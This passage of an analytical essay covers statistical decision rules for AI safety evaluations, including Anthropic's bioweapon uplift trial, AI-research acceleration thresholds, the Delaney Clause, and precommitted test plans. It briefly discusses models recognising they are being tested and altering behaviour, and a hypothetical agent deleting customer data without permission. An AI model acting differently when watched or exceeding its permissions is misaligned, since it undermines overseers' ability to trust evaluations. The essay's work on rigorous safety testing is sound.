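| 4 (3) | −0.9 | 8.9 | No | Yes |
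| 4 (0.5) | 3.2 | 4.8 | No | No |
| 12 (3) | 7.1 | 16.9 | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, the estimate is below 5 points and the trial hasn't shown that the model helps at all, but a developer who needs to rule out the danger must still restrict the model. The two rules disagree whenever the estimate is within 1.645 standard errors of 5 points. With a standard error of 3, they disagree for any estimate between about 0 and 10 points.

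The choice of rule also affects what kind of test a developer has reason to run. If a model truly raises success by 8 points, a trial with a standard error of 3 points would show that the increase exceeds 5 points only 26% of the time, compared with 91% for a standard error of 1 point. Developers who want to avoid safeguards therefore benefit from small, noisy trials if they only have to act on a demonstrated danger. They need precise trials if they have to rule the danger out, because a model that truly adds only 2 points would then avoid the restriction 26% of the time with a standard error of 3 points and 91% of the time with a standard error of 1 point.

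This is a good reason to require developers to rule out a danger when they run their own tests. But many harmless models will then have safeguards they don't need, which may block legitimate work such as vaccine research.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Neither rule takes account of what the safeguard costs or how bad the harm would be. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for maintenance jobs on its servers. Having a person supervise a job costs 1 unit and prevents any accident, and an accident costs 100. Supervision then pays for itself if

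probability of an accident × 100 > 1

so the break-even probability is 1%. If supervisors prevented only half of the accidents, it would be 2%.

The company tests the agent on 100 simulated jobs and sees no accidents. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate is 3%, so the true rate could be three times the break-even level of 1% or far below it. About 300 jobs without an accident would lower the bound to 1%, if the test detects every accident and the jobs are independent.

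A company that only wants to minimise its average cost could decide sooner, because it would use its average estimate of the accident rate instead of the upper bound. With a flat prior, 100 clean jobs give an average estimate of 1/102, or 0.98%. Leaving the agent unsupervised would then cost an average of 0.98 per job, slightly less than the cost of 1 for supervising it.

Running more tests, however, is clearly worthwhile. Suppose the company plans 10,000 jobs. It could first simulate another 200 and drop supervision only if it saw no more than two accidents. This would lower the expected cost of the 10,000 jobs from about 9,800 to about 7,000.

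The upper bound is a safer basis for a decision than the average when one accident would be irreversible or when the prior is little more than a guess. But using the bound becomes impractical as the potential harm grows. If the harm is 100,000 times the cost of the safeguard, the break-even probability is 0.001%, and a developer would need about 300,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound below it. For harms on that scale, the developer has to rely on other evidence or keep the safeguard.

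### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic faced an unresolved result in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. To test for this, it ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

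Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the control group scored 25% ± 13%, the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. The uplift (the score with the model divided by the control group's score) was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

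Both estimates are below 2.8, but the groups were small. The description of the trial doesn't define the ± figures, and the upper bound on the uplift depends heavily on what they mean. With nine people per group, the approximate one-sided 95% bounds are:

| If the ± figure is | Upper bound for Opus 4 | Upper bound for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation between participants | 3.4 | 2.3 |
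| Half the width of a 95% interval | 4.0 | Just under 2.8 |
| The standard error | 6.4 | 4.4 |

The trial does not rule out an uplift above 2.8 for Opus 4 under any of these readings. Anthropic reached the same conclusion, calling the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards as a provisional precaution, though it had not concluded that the model needed them. For Sonnet 4, the trial rules out an uplift above 2.8 under two of the three readings, and Anthropic released it with the lighter safeguards.

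Two sets of virology tasks also influenced these decisions. A score below 50% counted as ruling the danger out, a score above 80% counted as showing it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so these tasks did not rule out the danger for Sonnet 4 either. Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 4 remained below the upper threshold, which is how a developer would reason if it waited for a danger to be shown before acting. The case for releasing Sonnet 4 with lighter safeguards therefore rests more on the trial and on the experts who questioned the model and found it clearly weaker than Opus 4.

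Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that these evaluations don't provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in its precaution. These judgements are consistent because evidence that makes a danger plausible can justify a safeguard without proving the danger. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that companies often do the opposite, publishing strong results on dangerous tasks and calling the model safe without explaining why.

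OpenAI went through a similar process more quickly. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. On 1 September, less than four weeks later, it assigned the model that level. The precaution proved correct, but a single case doesn't show how often such precautions are necessary.

By September 2026, Anthropic was also less sure whether its models could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology research. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company said its 2025 models had been well below that level of capability, but the evidence for its newer models "is no longer certain", so it had added stronger safeguards.

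### A threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if the use of AI leads to a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. This speedup is harder to measure than uplift in a trial, because Anthropic has no control group that develops models without AI.

The company instead looks for a bend in the trend of its models' abilities. It combines many benchmarks into one index, fits one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first. The ratio depends heavily on the chosen date, called the breakpoint. Suppose an index stands at 100, 103, 106, 109, 112 and 121 in six successive quarters. If we draw straight lines between the end points of each stretch, a breakpoint at the fifth score gives slopes of 3 and 9 points per quarter, a ratio of 3. A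 breakpoint at the fourth score gives a ratio of 2, and one at the third gives 1.7.

Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the 2026 version of its policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part of the model's system card, reports slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the breakpoint. The model's index score was also imprecise because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

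Nearly all of that range is above 2, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration and that the model had not reached the threshold. It gave four reasons:

1. Anthropic could trace the gains to advances made by human researchers.
2. The trend reflects the AI models that helped to build Mythos Preview, and doesn't show what Mythos Preview itself could contribute.
3. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but progress doesn't speed up by the same factor.
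4. Some early claims of large contributions by AI did not hold up when the company investigated them.

Arithmetic supports the third reason. If AI makes half of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. AI would have to quadruple the speed of two thirds of the work to double the overall pace. The second reason is less reassuring because, if the measurement looks backwards, a model could pass the threshold well before the trend shows it. The first is hard for outsiders to check, and researchers who make an advance may have used AI to do so. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

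METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR argues that the company overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The same objection applies to any argument that a model is safe because it can't yet replace senior researchers. Anthropic used that argument as part of its case for Mythos Preview.

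The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, gives a narrower estimate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes a pace of progress 1.88 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic repeated the fit 100 times and got a result of 2 or more in 32 cases. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold, but thezvi objects that nobody can rule out a factor of 2 on these numbers, so the company should treat the threshold as met.

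The disagreement is about the decision rule, since the interval neither shows a doubling nor rules one out. If we read the 32 cases as a 32% probability, precautions are worth taking whenever the harm they would prevent is more than about three times the burden they impose. The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, which gives Anthropic some support. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data attributed about 80% of a similar acceleration to AI. Applying that share would lower the estimate to 1.7 and the interval to 1.5–2.0. But METR considers the share very uncertain, so it can't support a firm conclusion that the model is below the threshold.

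Anthropic had described the rise with Mythos Preview as a one-time jump, but with the new data it now finds that a lasting change of slope fits better. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in an update to the prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies if the company observes *or expects* the acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on the progress it expects from future models.

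Other critics want to know in advance what result would change a decision. The 2026 policy puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This makes sense when a measurement is too noisy to show which side of a threshold a model is on, but it makes decisions harder to challenge because no particular result commits the company to anything. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, criticizes the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

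### The Delaney Clause

American food regulators have dealt with a similar problem since 1958, when Congress passed the Delaney Clause. It prohibits any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", whatever the dose. In 1962, Congress made an exception for livestock drugs, allowing farmers to use a drug that causes cancer as long as an approved test found no residue of it in the meat.

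In practice, "no residue" meant less residue than the test could detect, so the limit became stricter each time chemists built a better instrument. The best-known case is DES, a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster. In the early 1970s, researchers used radioactively labelled DES to find residues that the approved test had missed. The meat contained no more DES than before and was no more dangerous, but farmers no longer met the "no residue" condition. After a long legal dispute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended the use of DES in livestock in 1979.

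In 1973, the FDA also proposed a definition that did not depend on the latest instrument. It would treat a residue as absent if it added no more than one in 100 million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. The FDA later relaxed this to one in a million, which became the final rule in 1987. Under this rule, regulators first work out the concentration that corresponds to the risk, so a more sensitive instrument no longer changes the limit. The drug's manufacturer must then provide a test that can measure that concentration.

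The number did not remove all the uncertainty, because nobody can directly observe a one-in-a-million risk. Toxicologists extrapolate it from animals given much larger doses, and the concentration they calculate depends on their assumptions. Regulators also could not apply the idea everywhere. When the FDA tried to approve two dyes with estimated lifetime cancer risks of one in 9 million and one in 19 billion, a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause made no exception for tiny risks. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead.

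A rule that an AI model must give no harmful answers in testing has the same flaw as a "no residue" rule. A model that answers harmfully once in 10,000 runs would pass a test of 1,000 runs 90% of the time and would almost certainly fail a test of 100,000. Developers who test more thoroughly would be more likely to fail, even if their models were no worse. A limit on the harm rate avoids this problem and determines how many runs the test needs.

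### Whether precaution can end

The main objection to requiring developers to rule out a danger is that they may never be able to. No test can prove that a rate is zero, so a cautious regulator can always ask for another one. New models make this worse, because a developer may have to start again before it has finished testing the last model. While testing continues, users go without a model that may be harmless.

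The objection is right about a rule that demands zero risk or leaves the required evidence open. A developer or regulator can avoid both problems by deciding three things before the test: how sensitive the test must be, which results will end the precaution, and when someone will review it. For the maintenance agent, the company could choose any of these plans, each of which gives an unacceptable agent with a 1% accident rate at most a 5% chance of passing:

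| Accidents allowed | Independent jobs needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% accident rate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

Under the shortest plan, a company will keep the safeguard on a good agent about a quarter of the time. It can avoid this by running more jobs, but it has to choose the plan in advance. If it starts with 299 jobs, extends the test to 473 after one failure and then to 628 after another, an agent with a 1% accident rate has a 9% chance of passing at some point.

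Anyone who sets a review date should also state in the plan whether the safeguard stays if the result is still unresolved by then. For a severe harm, it makes sense to keep the safeguard until a further fixed date. When the break-even rate is too low for any feasible test, the precaution can end only if better safeguards, a less harmful design or new evidence about the threat changes the calculation.

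Fixed waiting periods are another option when nobody can say whether a model has passed a threshold. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal requirement to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. A fixed period has a definite end, but evaluators still need to know what to find out during it. Amodei also proposed that the authorities be able to block training or use when a model's capabilities pass set limits without matching progress on safeguards. Applying those limits would again require a rule for unresolved measurements.

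Fixing a plan in advance also helps little if the developer can change it unseen. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees' and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Outsiders with that access could record the plan before the test and report any departures from it.

### Reporting an unresolved result

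Readers can apply their own decision rule only if a report gives them more than a verdict. However, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it examined reduce safety to pass or fail rates, without accounting for how severe a failure would be.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) makes recommendations based on the company's own experience. The three it puts first, as Ryan lists them in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, are to define what to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report the uncertainty. It also recommends documenting the set-up so that others can repeat the test. Graders need checking because, as Business Standard explains, they may rate an answer as safe for including a warning, even if the answer also contains harmful information.

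Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions that biologists ask about a laboratory paper: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? For example, a model's ability to find errors added to published laboratory instructions is not direct evidence that it can help a person work out why a real experiment failed. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the test score, not about whether the test represents the real task.

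A report should therefore also describe the test conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that simulate physical environments, recommends that every safety conclusion specify, among other things, the task, hazard, model version, threat, amount of testing and remaining uncertainty.

Evaluators should also estimate how much each known weakness could change the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card for Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model's recognition of a test influenced its choices (43% of audit transcripts) but gives little information about how its behaviour changed. If that recognition made 43% of 300 clean runs uninformative, only 171 would count, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 1.7%.

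For the maintenance agent, a report on an unresolved result could read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> The evaluators tested whether the agent deletes customers' data without permission when it has the same tools as in normal use. Before the test, the company calculated that human supervision pays for itself if this happens in more than 1% of jobs. The agent completed 300 different simulated jobs, once each. An AI grader flagged four of them, and two people who read the transcripts found no unauthorised deletion. In a separate check, the grader caught 45 of 50 planted deletions (90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%). Allowing for a 10% miss rate, the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate is 1.1%. In 60 jobs, the agent showed signs of recognising the test, and leaving these out raises the bound to 1.4%. The test has neither found the behaviour nor ruled out a rate that would justify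 supervision. It covers routine jobs in English and provides no evidence about users who try to mislead the agent. The company will keep supervising every job and will test 200 new scenarios by 1 March. It will end supervision of routine jobs in English if reviewers find no deletions in any of the 500 scenarios and the upper bound is below 1%. It will calculate that bound using the grader's lowest plausible sensitivity and leave out jobs in which the agent showed signs of recognising the test. If either condition is not met, supervision will continue, and an outside reviewer will reassess it on 1 June.
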